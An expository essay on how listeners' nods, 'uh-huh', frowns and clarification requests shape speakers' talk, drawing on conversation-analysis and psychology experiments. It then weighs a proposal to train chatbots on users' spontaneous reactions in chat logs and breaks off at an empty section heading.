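# Listener feedback in human conversation as a model for learning from chatbot users

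## What nods, "hmm" and "yeah" do in a conversation

Listener feedback is what a listener does, by voice, face or head, to show a speaker how the talk is coming across. Examples include nods, frowns, "hmm", "yeah" and "what?" Linguists have collected these signals since the early 1950s, and psychologists and sociologists began studying them later. Some AI researchers now argue that people who type to a chatbot give comparable signals in their replies, and that a language model, the program that produces a chatbot's text, could learn from those replies. Whether it could depends largely on what the signals do in human conversation.

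In this invented example, Ana is telling Ben how to walk to the station. She tells him to go down the hill, and he nods. She tells him to keep going past the church, and he says "uh-huh" as she starts on the next part. She then tells him to turn left at the big grey building. Ben frowns and asks, "Left at the bank?" Ana says no, she meant the library, which comes before the bank. "Oh, the library," says Ben. Ana warns him about the steps behind it, where she slipped on the ice last week and landed on her wrist. Ben winces and says, "Oh no." When Ana adds that walking is much quicker than the bus, Ben says "yeah," but he then thanks her and takes the bus.

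Ben said about a dozen words, and his responses did several different things. His nod and "uh-huh" let Ana go on. His frown and question stopped her to fix a problem. His "oh no" reacted to the fall, and would have made no sense after "past the church". His last "yeah" left Ana falsely believing that he meant to walk.

### Carrying on and reacting

A short listener signal that does not take over the turn to speak, such as a nod or "uh-huh", is usually called a backchannel. The term comes from the linguist Victor Yngve, who objected in 1970 to describing conversation as one person sending and the other receiving, because the speaker also receives something. *Listeners as Co-Narrators* (Bavelas, Coates and Johnson, 2000) quotes Yngve's description of a "back channel" that brings the speaker "short messages such as 'yes' and 'uh-huh'".

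Later writers extended the word to cover requests for clarification and even finishing the other person's sentence. The sociologist Emanuel Schegloff, in *Discourse as an Interactional Achievement* (1982), thought this confused different things. In ordinary conversation, anyone may start talking when the current speaker reaches the end of a sentence, or of a phrase that could stand as one. This favours short turns, since a speaker can give long directions or tell a story only if the listener passes up a series of chances to talk. A listener can pass one up aloud by saying "uh-huh", which Schegloff called a continuer. It shows that the listener understands the speaker is in the middle of something and should carry on. The listener also passes up the chance to ask "huh?" or "who?", so "uh-huh" and "huh?" are alternatives, and it makes little sense to count them as the same thing. For that reason,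 "left at the bank?" is not a backchannel in the sense used here.

Continuers can go wrong, which shows how much a listener commits to by making one. In a recording of Schegloff's, a man rang a radio phone-in about a woman on an earlier programme, who had signed a contract with nasty small print for her son, a minor. The caller said he had come across a similar case in which the judge declared the contract void, which was both the end and the point of his story. The host said "mhhm", as if waiting for more, and the caller had to spell out that the case might help the woman.

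Ben's "oh no" is what Goodwin (1986), in *Between and within*, called an assessment. Goodwin distinguished assessments from continuers by how speakers respond to them. In one recording, a woman named Hyla is telling Nancy about a girl of fifteen or sixteen whose mother won't let her wear nail polish or short skirts. Nancy says "uh huh" on the last syllable of "sixteen", and Hyla goes straight on to the mother without waiting for her to finish. A moment later Nancy says "oh wow", and this time Hyla waits. She has just remembered something else, but she breathes in until the exact moment the "wow" ends, then immediately blurts it out. In other recordings, speakers add a few words to a sentence that was already complete, or draw out an "and" and then start again with a second "and", so that the assessment doesn't overlap with the next thing they have to say.

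Goodwin's explanation is that "uh huh" treats the last remark as a step towards something further, so the speaker has no reason to wait for it before going on. "Oh wow" responds to that remark in particular and would be out of place if it overlapped the next one. The examples are few, and nearly all of them feature Hyla. But *Contributing to Discourse* (Clark and Schaefer, 1989) reports figures from a much larger body of British conversation. Listeners' continuers, such as "uh huh", overlapped the speaker's talk 45 percent of the time, which fits the half of the pattern that concerns "uh huh".

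Bavelas and colleagues drew much the same distinction by asking what a response adds to a story. They filmed students telling a stranger about a close call, and sorted the stranger's responses by whether they would suit any story. A nod with "mhm" after "We stayed in an RV park" is a generic response, since it would do equally well in a lecture. When a narrator said that a truck had flipped over an embankment, the listener looked concerned, which is a specific response. Specific responses include more than Goodwin's assessments. When one narrator was saying that he had climbed a cliff like an idiot instead of taking the road, the listener supplied the words "going up the road", and the narrator then used them. The distinction depends on what a response means, not on whether it is spoken. Nods and winces are both silent, but nods are usually generic and winces are usually specific. On average,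 specific responses also came later, because a listener needs to have heard some of the story before reacting to its content.

Two analysts who did not know the researchers' hypotheses agreed on 95 percent of these classifications. That figure excludes smiles and laughs that came on their own, because Bavelas and colleagues found no reliable way to classify them. A lone smile or laugh might be politeness, amusement at the story, or a way of keeping the conversation pleasant.

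### How much a "yeah" settles

Ana could not tell what Ben was saying yes to with his last "yeah". *On the Semantics and Pragmatics of Linguistic Feedback* (Allwood, Nivre and Ahlsén, 1992) helps here by distinguishing four levels on which a listener may give feedback: contact, perception, understanding and attitude. The listener shows whether he or she is willing and able to continue the contact, perceive the message, understand it, and react to it in other ways (Allwood and Ahlsén, 1999). Agreement, refusal, pleasure and alarm all belong to the fourth level, attitude.

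Communication between Ana and Ben can fail at any of the four levels. If Ben starts reading his phone, she has lost contact. If a lorry goes past and he says "sorry?", he has not heard her. "Left at the bank?" means he heard but is unsure what she meant. "I think I'll take the bus" would have meant that he understood but did not want to follow the advice. Somebody who has understood a remark has normally heard it, and somebody who has heard it is still listening, but a person can listen without hearing a remark or hear it without understanding it. Ana could reasonably take Ben's "yeah" to mean that he was listening and had heard and understood her, but it did not show his attitude to the advice, which she assumed.

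Schegloff explains why speakers can easily mistake "uh-huh" for a sign of understanding or agreement. After any remark, a listener could ask the speaker to clarify something. A listener who says "uh-huh" passes up that chance, so the speaker concludes that nothing needed clarifying. People who are about to disagree often begin with such a question ("You want to do *what*?"), so the speaker also takes its absence as agreement. Either conclusion may be wrong, because the listener may be lost and hoping that the next sentence will help, or may be saving an objection for the end. In Schegloff's analysis, a listener who says "uh-huh" only claims to understand, and people who have relied on that claim have sometimes regretted it. "Uh-huh" is much more reliable as a signal to continue, because the listener gives up the turn by saying it.

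The best-known case of mistaking listener feedback for agreement comes from Japanese, where the signals are called *aizuchi*. They include *hai*, *ee* and *un*, which dictionaries translate as "yes" and which run from most to least formal, and *naruhodo*, roughly "I see". *The Influence of Robot Verbal Support on Human Team Members* (Sebo, Dong and colleagues, 2020) notes that these signals are frequent and that speakers sometimes actively draw them out. Suppose a foreign supplier presents an offer in Tokyo, with delivery in March and payment in advance. The buyer says *hai* after each item, and that evening the supplier reports a deal. The next morning the buyer explains that the terms would be difficult. The supplier feels cheated, though nobody has broken a promise. Each *hai* signalled contact, perception and understanding, but not the buyer's attitude to the terms. The supplier had translated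 the word as "yes" and taken it as acceptance, when the buyer had not yet considered whether to accept.

Outsiders make this mistake often enough to cause real difficulty in business. But English works the same way. A listener who says "Yeah, yeah, right" during a long complaint isn't necessarily agreeing with it. People who grew up with a set of signals presumably have more practice in telling "I follow" from "I agree", but Ana, who shares a language with Ben, still confused the two.

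A speaker also has to work out things that the four levels don't cover. Oertel, Jonell and colleagues (2021), in *Towards an Engagement-Aware Attentive Artificial Listener for Multi-Party Interactions*, list acceptance, rejection, confirmation and agreement among the things a backchannel can convey, besides encouragement to go on, and point out that delivery can change the meaning. The signal's place in the conversation can change it too. In another of Schegloff's phone-in recordings, a caller acts out hailing a taxi, shouting as she does so, and gets an "mm hm". She drops the story and tells the host that she is waving her arm in her living room as she speaks, and then he laughs. The "mm hm" looks like an ordinary continuer in a transcript, but the caller seems to have expected a laugh in its place. Schegloff also suggests that the same token four or five times in a row can hint at boredom,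 whereas a mixture of "uh-huh", "yeah" and "right" would pass as normal interest.

### Grounding and repair

Speakers put up with all this uncertainty because they rarely need to be sure. Herbert Clark and Edward Schaefer, psychologists at Stanford, built their theory of conversation on that observation. In their theory, Ana's remark becomes a full contribution only once she and Ben have established that he has understood it, to what Clark and Schaefer call "a criterion sufficient for current purposes". This joint work is called grounding. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, add that understanding is never perfect, so people settle for understanding each other well enough to go on.

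When people have not heard or understood something, they stop to fix the problem, which is called repair. Clark and Schaefer take their examples from the London-Lund corpus, a collection of casual British conversations that researchers taped in secret in and around universities. In one, a man asks another how much time off Norman gets. The second man says "pardon", the first repeats the question, and the second answers "oh, only Friday and Monday". From "pardon", the first man learns only that the other missed the whole question. A listener can be far more exact. When somebody asks what to do about "this boy" and the listener replies "Duveen?", the speaker knows that the listener understood everything except which boy.

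In other cases the speaker discovers the problem. Someone asks who evaluates a property and is told that the building society's surveyor does. The first speaker replies, "No, I meant who decides what price it'll go on the market." The person who answered hadn't noticed the misunderstanding, so they had no reason to ask for clarification. The wrong answer revealed it to the first speaker. A bare "mm hmm" would have kept it hidden, although the essay *Third Turn Repair* includes cases in which a speaker has second thoughts and fixes a remark after the listener has said only "mm hmm".

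So some responses are better evidence than others. Clark and Schaefer rank five kinds, from the weakest to the strongest. Applied to Ben, they are:

1. Continued attention. He keeps looking at Ana.
2. Starting the relevant next contribution. He asks how long the walk takes.
3. Acknowledgement. He nods, or says "uh-huh" or "yeah".
4. Demonstration. He says, "So I turn off before I get to the bank."
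5. Display. He repeats her words: "Left at the library."

A bare acknowledgement ranks in the middle as evidence of understanding, below a demonstration. Ben can say "yeah" whether or not he has understood, and it will sound the same. If he puts the route into his own words, Ana can check it and hear any mistake. Clark and Schaefer mention that half-listening spouses and children provoke the question "are you really listening?"

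The paper calls the ranking rough, and two of its placements look doubtful. People can repeat a phrase without understanding it, such as an address in a foreign language, so a display shows little more than that they heard correctly. A paraphrase is usually a better test of understanding. The second kind, a relevant next contribution, also seems to be ranked too low, because it can carry more information than any number of nods. "Only Friday and Monday" is such a contribution, and it shows that the man took the question to be about days off. Had he replied "about six hundred pounds a month", the other speaker would have known at once that he had misheard.

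How strong the evidence of understanding should be depends on the purpose. For gossip, continued attention is often enough. When one speaker in the corpus gives another a book's catalogue number, the first says "F six two", the second repeats it, the first says "yes", and the second says "thanks very much". Each step is weaker evidence than the one before. Clark and Schaefer think this is necessary, because otherwise every "yes" would need its own "yes" and the speakers would never reach the next subject. People also break information into smaller pieces when they expect difficulty. A woman reading out a London bank's address over the telephone gives it in six pieces and waits for a "yes" or a "yeah" after most of them. When the listener misses the street number, she repeats it slowly before going on to the street.

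### How often listeners respond

Backchannels are among the most common things people say. Jurafsky and colleagues, cited by Sebo and colleagues, counted about 205,000 utterances in American English telephone calls, where listeners could respond only by voice, and found that 19 percent were backchannels. In the London-Lund conversations, listeners acknowledged what they were hearing after a median of nine words in turns of thirty words or more. The true rate must have been higher, because the recordings are audio only and listeners also nod. In the group conversations that Oertel and colleagues studied, nods outnumbered vocal backchannels.

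Counts from video are more complete. The attentive listeners in the close-call study produced about thirteen generic and nearly four specific responses in the first minute of a story, or one response every three and a half seconds. De Kok and Heylen (2012), in *Analyzing nonverbal listener responses using parallel recordings of multiple listeners*, found a lower rate of 7.7 a minute in Dutch conversations over a video link. They counted only head movements and facial expressions, and their speakers were summarising a film clip or reciting a recipe, which gives a listener less reason to gasp than a story about a near-accident.

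In the Dutch recordings, three people listened to the same speaker at the same time, each believing they were the only listener, so the recordings can be used to check whether different listeners respond at the same points. Mostly they did not. De Kok and Heylen found 1,125 moments when only one of the three responded, 462 when two did, and 128 when all three did. The speaker could see only one of the listeners, but this probably explains little of the difference, because the other two responded at nearly the same rate. Listeners have a choice about when to respond, so a speaker can infer very little from a missing nod at any one moment.

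Many backchannels are replies to an unspoken request, which the speaker makes by looking at the listener. *Listener Responses as a Collaborative Process* (Bavelas, Coates and Johnson, 2002) describes the same routine in nine pairs of strangers. While telling a story, the speaker looks away much of the time, then glances at the listener. Their eyes meet, the listener nods or says "mm", and the speaker looks away again and goes on. When one young woman explains that her sister calls her Surefoot Charlotte because she always trips, three of her listener's four responses come during such a glance. If the listener didn't respond, or responded hesitantly, a speaker might repeat the point or explain it further.

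### How developers train chatbots

Axelsson and colleagues (2022) argue that a robot or chatbot needs feedback for the same reason a human speaker does, to find out whether what it said had the intended effect. But most of what a chatbot can do comes from training before the conversation starts. Developers first have a language model predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, and adjust the model's internal numbers after each attempt to improve its predictions. The resulting model can continue a text but does not reliably answer a question, so developers then train it on examples of good answers. Next comes preference training, which makes answers that people favoured more likely and others less likely. This uses solicited ratings, meaning judgments that a system asks for, such as when a paid rater picks the better of two answers or a user clicks a thumbs up. Since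 people cannot rate every answer, developers often train a second program, a reward model, to score answers as people would, and adjust the chatbot towards higher scores. They also train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as sums and code. A user's remark during a chat affects later answers in that chat, because the model works from the conversation so far. The remark does not change the model itself unless the developer later trains the model on the conversation, as those who want models to learn from users' spontaneous reactions propose.

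## What happens to speakers when listener feedback changes

If speakers use listener feedback, they should talk differently when the listener cannot give any, or gives a different kind. Psychologists have tested this with experiments since 1951. Some cut off the listener's voice or hid the listener's hands. Others distracted the listener or, more recently, replaced the listener with an animated figure whose nods and frowns they control.

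### Finding a name for an odd shape

Several of these experiments use a matching game. Two people have the same set of pictures of odd figures with no obvious names. One person describes each figure in turn, and the other picks it out. When they have finished the set, they play again with the same figures.

The descriptions get shorter quickly from round to round. One pair quoted in Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) used 54 words and six turns on a figure in the first round, 11 words by the third, and four by the sixth. From the second round on, the speaker used phrases like "the person climbing the stairs" or simply "stair climber".

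Anyone who describes the same shape six times will probably get quicker with practice, but Krauss and Weinheimer (1966) found that the listener's feedback matters too. Their speakers gave instructions over an intercom while the experimenters reduced or removed the feedback. Bavelas and colleagues, who summarise the experiment, report that speakers then used more words. In a similar task in 1977, Krauss and three colleagues delayed the feedback, and speakers again used more words.

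Feedback can shorten a description because the speaker learns from it which words have worked. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) describe how the speaker offers a phrase and the listener either accepts it or helps to repair, expand or replace it until both are satisfied. A first attempt is often long and provisional, with hedges such as "sort of". Galati and Brennan (2010) explain that once the listener has accepted or changed it, the speaker drops the hedges and the two people settle on the same term. A speaker who hears nothing back presumably has to keep the hedges and the alternatives, because the listener might need any of them.

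Listeners sometimes supply words that the speaker then adopts. In an exchange that Bavelas and colleagues take from Schober and Clark (1989), a speaker struggles to describe a figure that looks like "a dancer or something really weird". The listener asks which way the head is tilted, says "mm-hm" to the answer, which lets the speaker carry on, and then suggests "a big fat leg". In later rounds the speaker uses the suggestion, calling the figure "the dancer with the big fat leg".

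Schober and Clark were mainly interested in people who hear a conversation but cannot take part in it. Their overhearers listened to the same descriptions as the person playing the game and tried to pick out the same figures, but could not ask questions or say they were lost. They made more mistakes than the player did. Those who began listening in the third round, when the pair had already agreed on some names for the figures, did worse than those who had listened from the start. *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024), a paper on language models and grounding, describes this as the difference between building an understanding together and only consuming the result.

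Even so, the overhearers did far better than chance, so most of what they needed was in the words themselves. But they could not influence when the speaker stopped explaining. The speaker went on to the next figure once the other player was satisfied, even if an overhearer was still confused. Kraut, Lewis and Swezey (1982) found a similar benefit outside the matching game when they asked people to summarise a film. Listeners understood the summary better when they could respond to it.

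### Instructing a builder

A wrong choice in the matching game shows only that the description failed somewhere. Clark and Krych (2004), in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, chose a task that let them watch speakers change their instructions mid-sentence. One student, the director, had a model of six to eight large Lego blocks. Another, the builder, had to copy it from a heap of loose blocks without seeing it. Each pair did this for ten models.

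In 28 pairs, the two students could talk as much as they liked. For half of these pairs, a low barrier kept the director from seeing the builder's hands and blocks. Ten more directors recorded their instructions on tape, and ten builders worked from the tapes a week later, stopping and rewinding as often as they wanted.

Pairs took 90 seconds per model when the director could see the blocks and 194 seconds when the barrier hid them. They also used more than twice as many words with the barrier, largely because the builder had to describe what they had done and the director had to confirm it. In the one model that Clark and Krych timed in detail, this checking took up 21 percent of the time with the barrier and 5 percent without it. But the barrier hardly affected accuracy. The 28 pairs got only 12 of their 280 models wrong, with just one block out of place in each.

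The builders who worked from tapes got 39 percent of the models wrong, compared with 5 percent for pairs who could talk but not see the blocks. Their results also varied widely, from two models wrong for the best taped pair to all ten for the worst. When Clark and Krych gave the worst tape to a new builder, he got nine wrong, so the instructions seem to have been mostly at fault. The directors could study each model for as long as they wanted before speaking, but this did not make up for having no listener.

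The comparison isn't perfect, because after each model the experimenter showed the pairs who could talk any mistakes they had made. Their directors could learn from one model to the next, whereas a director talking to a tape recorder never found out whether an instruction had worked. This extra feedback probably explains only a little of the difference, because the pairs who could talk made so few mistakes that they had little to learn from.

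The videos show directors using feedback within a fraction of a second. One director, Jane, is partway through telling Ken where to put a block, and has said "the right hand half of the", when he holds it over the correct spot. She says "yes" 0.3 seconds later, then finishes the phrase with "of the green rectangle". In another clip, Tess tries a block over four places in about four seconds, and Susan rejects the first three and accepts the last. In the sixteen short clips that Clark and Krych studied closely, directors broke off what they were saying at least 44 times in response to something the builder did.

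In these clips, two thirds of the builders' hand actions did nothing to build the model and mostly served to communicate with the director. Builders held up a block for the director to inspect, or held it over a spot as if to ask "here?" On 29 occasions a builder delayed the expected next step, for example by holding a block high above the model without choosing a place for it. The director gave more information every time, and never answered with a plain "yes". These pauses worked much as Ben's frown did when he was unsure which grey building Ana meant.

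Seeing each other's faces mattered much less. For half of each pair's models, Clark and Krych put up a second barrier that hid the two students' faces from each other and changed nothing else. Models took eight seconds less when the faces were visible, a difference that could be due to chance. Nods and frowns may have added little in this task, because a director who could see a block in the wrong place didn't need a puzzled look as well, and one who couldn't see it could ask.

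### Telling a story to someone who isn't following

A director needs the builder to get something right, so both have a reason to pay attention to each other. Storytelling is a harder test because the listener knows nothing about the story and has no task to complete. In the close-call study where they distinguished generic from specific responses, Bavelas and colleagues also tested whether an inattentive listener makes the storyteller tell the story worse.

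Their first experiment used 39 pairs. In 29 of them, the listener had to listen, or to be ready to summarise or retell the story. In the other ten, the listener had to work out the number of days until Christmas while the narrator talked. Three raters, who could see only the narrator, scored how well each story was told on a scale of 1 to 5. Narrators with attentive listeners averaged 3.10, and those whose listeners were counting averaged 2.15. Other raters, who read only plot summaries, found the two sets of stories equally promising.

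The narrators had heard the listener's instructions, however, and might not have bothered to tell a good story to someone who was busy with a calendar. The second experiment, with 24 new pairs, dealt with this problem by giving half of the listeners a task that the narrators did not know about. These listeners had to count the words that began with *t*, pressing a button under the table for each one. Counting forced them to look attentive and concentrate on every word, but kept them from following the story.

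Counting reduced listeners' specific responses, such as winces and gasps, from about two a minute to almost none. Nods and "mhm" continued at about four fifths of their usual rate. Bavelas and colleagues then scored each story's ending for up to three faults: being choppy, stopping abruptly or rambling on, and labouring the point that the danger had been real. Stories told to counting listeners averaged 2.25 faults, compared with 0.40 for the others.

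One of the narrators was a former logger and a skilful storyteller. He and his partner had misjudged the height of a tree, and it fell towards them along a narrow corridor with no side exits. They ran, and the end of the tree clipped his foot like a whip. At this point his listener nodded slightly and smiled. The logger said, "I don't know how exciting that is," and explained again that there had been no escape route. He then digressed about how much fun it was to rappel down trees and finished with "So... that's all!"

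He had received nods all the way through, but no sign that the listener had registered the danger. Bavelas and colleagues think the lack of such specific responses made the stories falter, though they admit they cannot prove it. A flat story also gives a listener less to wince at, and the usual statistical test for this kind of cause assumes that influence runs in only one direction. Because listeners were assigned to the two tasks at random, we can be fairly confident that distracted listeners made the stories worse. It is harder to say which part of their behaviour was responsible, since a person hunting for *t*s stares constantly, and narrators may have found that odd in itself.

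### Changing one signal at a time

An animated listener can leave out one signal, such as a wince, and keep everything else the same, which a human listener can't do. Hömke, Holler and Levinson (2018), in *Eye blinks are perceived as communicative signals in human face-to-face interaction*, built three avatars that asked people questions such as "How was your weekend, what did you do?" An assistant watched and listened to each answer from another room, and pressed a button whenever it seemed natural to show understanding. The assistant did not know what the button did. With one avatar, each press produced a nod and a short blink of about a fifth of a second. With another, it produced the same nod and a blink three times as long. With the third, it produced nothing.

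The 35 Dutch speakers talked for an average of 40.8 seconds per answer when the listener's blinks were short, and about 2.9 seconds less when the blinks were long. None reported noticing that the blinks differed, and fewer than half had noticed any blinking. Hömke and colleagues interpret a long blink as a signal that the listener has heard enough. But they point out that speakers may have taken it as a request to stop, whether or not the listener had understood.

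The experiment on frowns tested a signal with the opposite meaning. In *Eyebrow movements as signals of communicative problems in human face-to-face interaction*, Hömke, Levinson and colleagues (2025) began with recordings of ordinary Dutch conversations. When listeners furrowed their brows while asking for clarification, speakers were more likely to clarify the remark than simply to repeat it or answer yes or no. In a few cases a furrow without words seemed to be enough to get a clarification. But many other things happen at the same moment in a real conversation, so the researchers used avatars again.

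The researchers analysed 34 speakers, after excluding one man who looked away too much and another whose long answers forced them to cut his session short. Answers to an avatar that only nodded averaged 41.4 seconds. When the avatar furrowed its brows in place of some of the nods, answers were about 3.8 seconds longer, or roughly eight to eleven extra words. A difference of 3.3 seconds remained after the researchers subtracted every pause, "uh" and "um", so most of the extra time was speech rather than hesitation.

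Furrows had replaced about two in five nods, so speakers might have been reacting to the missing nods rather than the furrows. The experiment therefore included a third avatar that did nothing when it would otherwise have furrowed its brows. Answers to this avatar averaged 41.9 seconds, almost the same as for the one that always nodded, so the furrows, rather than the missing nods, seem to have lengthened the answers.

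In both experiments, the effects were only a few seconds in answers of about forty seconds, and some barely reached statistical significance. The researchers measured how long people talked but not what they said, so we can't tell whether the extra words made the answers clearer. The effects did seem fairly general. Hömke and colleagues expected people who scored high on an empathy questionnaire to be more responsive, but found no reliable sign of this in either study.

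Speakers use listeners' reactions whether or not the listeners mean them as signals. Darwin noticed that people furrow their brows when they are thinking hard alone, so a furrow may be only a symptom of difficulty that speakers have learned to read as a request for help. Clark and Krych likewise distinguish signals, which both people treat as meaning something, from symptoms, which only reveal the listener's state of mind.

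### Why the missing nods made so little difference

The result for missing nods seems to contradict the study of distracted listeners. The contrast is even sharper in the blink experiment, where speakers talked for about as long when the avatar gave no feedback during their answers as when it nodded with short blinks.

Hömke and colleagues suggest that speakers quickly stopped expecting the silent avatar to respond. After giving one answer and getting no response, speakers may have concluded that it could not respond, and talked as if to an answering machine. A storyteller whose listener looks straight at them but doesn't react when a tree falls in the story still knows that the listener can react. Hömke and colleagues cite research by Kuhlen and Brennan (2010) that supports the idea that the effect of feedback depends on what the speaker expects from the listener.

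This explanation doesn't work for the eyebrow experiment. The avatar that left out some nods still gave most of them, so speakers had good reason to think it could nod. A simpler explanation is that speakers don't expect a nod at any particular moment. De Kok and Heylen's listeners mostly responded at different points, so speakers must be used to missing nods.

The two sets of experiments also measured different things. Bavelas and colleagues found in both of their experiments that distracted listeners had no significant effect on the length of a story, but speakers told the stories less well. The avatar experiments might have found the same harm if they had measured it, but nobody rated how well the speakers answered. The closest check was in the blink study, where the researchers counted pauses in 108 answers and found no differences. The avatars also never winced or gasped during an answer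 in any condition, and those were the responses that distracted listeners lost almost entirely.

The experiment also doesn't show that nods have no effect. The difference between the avatar that always nodded and the one that sometimes didn't was 0.4 seconds, with a margin of error of more than three seconds in either direction, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect nearly as large as that of the furrows. Hömke and colleagues note that some of their tests had low statistical power, meaning they were unlikely to detect a real effect.

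The experiments give better evidence that speakers respond to signs of trouble than that they respond to routine nods. Directors gave more information whenever a builder hesitated, and people talked for longer to an avatar that frowned. We would expect this if speakers use feedback to decide whether to change course, because a frown is a reason to explain, while a nod gives a speaker who is already planning to go on no reason to change. But some favourable signals also change what speakers do. A long blink shortened people's answers, and in the matching game, acceptance let speakers drop words they no longer needed.

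### How long the changes last

Nearly all of these changes happened within a single conversation. Jane said "yes" to Ken within a third of a second, and people added a few words to an answer while the avatar was still in front of them. None of the experimenters tested whether the same speakers gave better instructions or told better stories to somebody else the following week.

Bavelas and colleagues describe an experiment by Pasupathi, Stallworth and Murdoch (1998) in which speakers told an assigned story to a listener who was secretly counting words that began with *th*. These speakers later remembered less of the story than speakers with attentive listeners did. The listener affected speakers' memory of the story, which is different from improving their ability to tell stories.

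The matching game comes closer to learning, because a name that the listener has accepted carries over to the next round. "The dancer with the big fat leg" is a better description than the speaker's first attempt, and the speaker did not have to work it out again. But the speaker has mainly learned what to call one figure when talking to one person. Schober and Clark's latecomers, who had missed the rounds in which the pair settled on their names, had more trouble following the descriptions, even though these had become quicker and easier for the two players.

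## The case for learning from users' spontaneous reactions

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, want chatbots to get something more lasting out of listener feedback than help with the conversation under way. They propose collecting the comments that users make on a chatbot's answers in the course of a chat, and training language models on them. One user's "no, that's wrong" could then improve the answers that other users get. Their argument has four premises:

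1. People who talk to each other can tell from the conversation itself whether the other person is satisfied, without asking for a score.
2. Chatbot users also react to answers without anyone asking them to.
3. A program can find these reactions in records of chats.
4. Training a language model on them makes it better.

If all four are true, ordinary chats contain a large supply of human feedback that developers could use alongside ratings.

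Only the first premise rests on research into human conversation. To support it, Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite work by Janet Bavelas and Jennifer Gerwing on listeners in face-to-face dialogue, and a study of gaze in conversations held through an interpreter. They test the other three premises, which are claims about chatbot users and language models, on records of chats. The argument therefore depends less on the human research than the order of the premises suggests. Whether developers have a reason to use users' reactions depends on whether users do react and whether training on those reactions helps, however people listen to each other.

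The first premise also goes a little further than the research behind it. The paper describes "hmm", "yeah" and nods as signs of understanding and agreement, but the premise is about satisfaction. Ana could tell that Ben was following her directions, but she still misjudged his opinion of them.

Before this paper, *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (Li, 2016) and *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) had argued that a chatbot should learn from conversation because people do. Both cited the same two works, one on people learning a second language and one on feedback in teaching, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite them too. But a teacher corrects a pupil's grammar so that the pupil will do better next time, whereas Ben nodded so that Ana would go on. Research on teaching gives better support than research on nods for the idea of learning from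 corrections.

Since the 2024 paper, researchers have trained models on users' replies with newer methods. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) answer critics who found the replies too noisy to be much use.

### Advantages over asking for ratings

The most obvious advantage of spontaneous reactions is that users write them for free, whereas developers usually have to pay for solicited ratings. Developers still have to find the reactions, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues did this with a language model, which took about ten seconds per chat on one graphics chip. At that speed, one chip could process all the chats they used in about 39 days.

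Users also keep producing new reactions as they chat, whereas a set of paid ratings stops growing when the money runs out and covers only the mistakes of models that existed at the time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that training data should change as models do. Hancock and colleagues found a small benefit from this with a chatbot that asked unhappy users what it should have said. When they retrained it halfway through collecting these suggestions, so that the second half addressed its newer mistakes, it scored 0.4 percentage points higher on their test than when they collected all the suggestions at once.

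Spontaneous reactions may also be closer to real use, because the person reacting wanted the answer. How close depends on where the chats come from, since someone testing a chatbot with a riddle isn't much like someone who needs a letter written. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took their chats from *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, a million chats that Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gathered from their free website between April and August 2023. The site offered 25 models, and about half the chats were with its default, a small open model called Vicuna-13B. Visitors could also compare two models side by side and vote for the better one, and the site published a league table. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, describe the site's users as people who came to evaluate models, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) likewise calls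 the chats evaluation sessions.

This probably doesn't affect how often people react. Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran the same search on WildChat, whose users got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their chats. The search flagged reactions in 485 of the first 1,000 WildChat conversations with more than one exchange, and in 454 of the first 1,000 from LMSYS. It makes many mistakes, but there is no obvious reason they would hide a large difference between the two sites.

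The last advantage is what the paper calls anchoring. A person wrote the reaction, so anyone can look up the words and check what they refer to. This is an advantage over LLM judges, which developers often use to save the expense of human raters, but which tend to score long answers higher whether or not they are good. It is not an advantage over solicited ratings, since a thumbs up also comes from a person. But from a written reaction such as "no, I meant Tuesday", the developer can also learn what should have been different.

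### What users write

Don-Yehiya and colleagues define feedback as any part of a user's message that refers to the chatbot's last answer, and they sort it into five categories. Four come from *Learning From Free-Text Human Feedback* (Petrak, Moosavi and colleagues, 2023), which studies how people respond to mistakes in six collections of dialogues. Don-Yehiya and colleagues added the fifth, praise.

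Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg, and the chatbot answers "ten minutes". For each category, the table gives an invented reply and the number of real cases that one of the paper's authors found by reading chats.

| Category | What the user might write next | Cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | "How many minutes do I boil an egg for a soft yolk?" | 37 |
| Correction | "No, I wanted it runny." | 18 |
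| Bare complaint | "That's wrong." | 13 |
| Request for clarification | "Is that from when the water boils?" | 24 |
| Praise | "Great, thanks!" | 9 |

Every kind of feedback except praise counts as negative. Of the four negative kinds, a request for clarification is the mildest, because the user thinks the answer was broadly right but wants more of it.

These 101 cases came from the first 300 LMSYS chats in which the user wrote more than once. The author dropped chats that were offensive or not in English, which left 223, and 77 of those contained at least one case. That is 35 percent of the remaining chats, or 26 percent of the original 300; the paper reports about 30 percent. A second person relabelled the first 100 chats. The two labellers' agreement on whether there was feedback was 0.65, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Where both saw feedback, they chose the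 same category 79 percent of the time.

So users do react unasked, as the second premise requires, but the percentage covers only chats that continued past the first answer, which is about a third of the million LMSYS chats. If the hand count is typical, roughly one chat in nine overall contains a reaction. Most of the other users left after one answer, and the record doesn't show whether they got what they needed or gave up.

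Most of the cases also need some interpretation. Only 40 of the 101 are corrections, complaints or praise, which comment on the answer. In the other 61, the reader has to infer dissatisfaction from what the user asked next. That inference is often safe, but a visitor to a site for comparing chatbots might repeat a question to see whether the answer changes, without having disliked the first one.

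Users are blunter with chatbots than people are with each other. Petrak and colleagues found that people tended to hint politely at another person's mistake but told chatbots "You're wrong". The researchers asked nine colleagues to label samples of both kinds of dialogue. Agreement on how a speaker had responded to a mistake was close to chance for conversations between people, at 0.06 or less on a similar scale, and between 0.40 and 0.48 for conversations with a chatbot. This supports the third premise, because a program has a better chance of finding a complaint that people can recognise. It doesn't support the 2024 paper's suggestion that users' reactions may resemble the feedback people give each other, since the reactions are easy to find partly because users are less tactful with chatbots than with people.

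### Whether users react more than they used to

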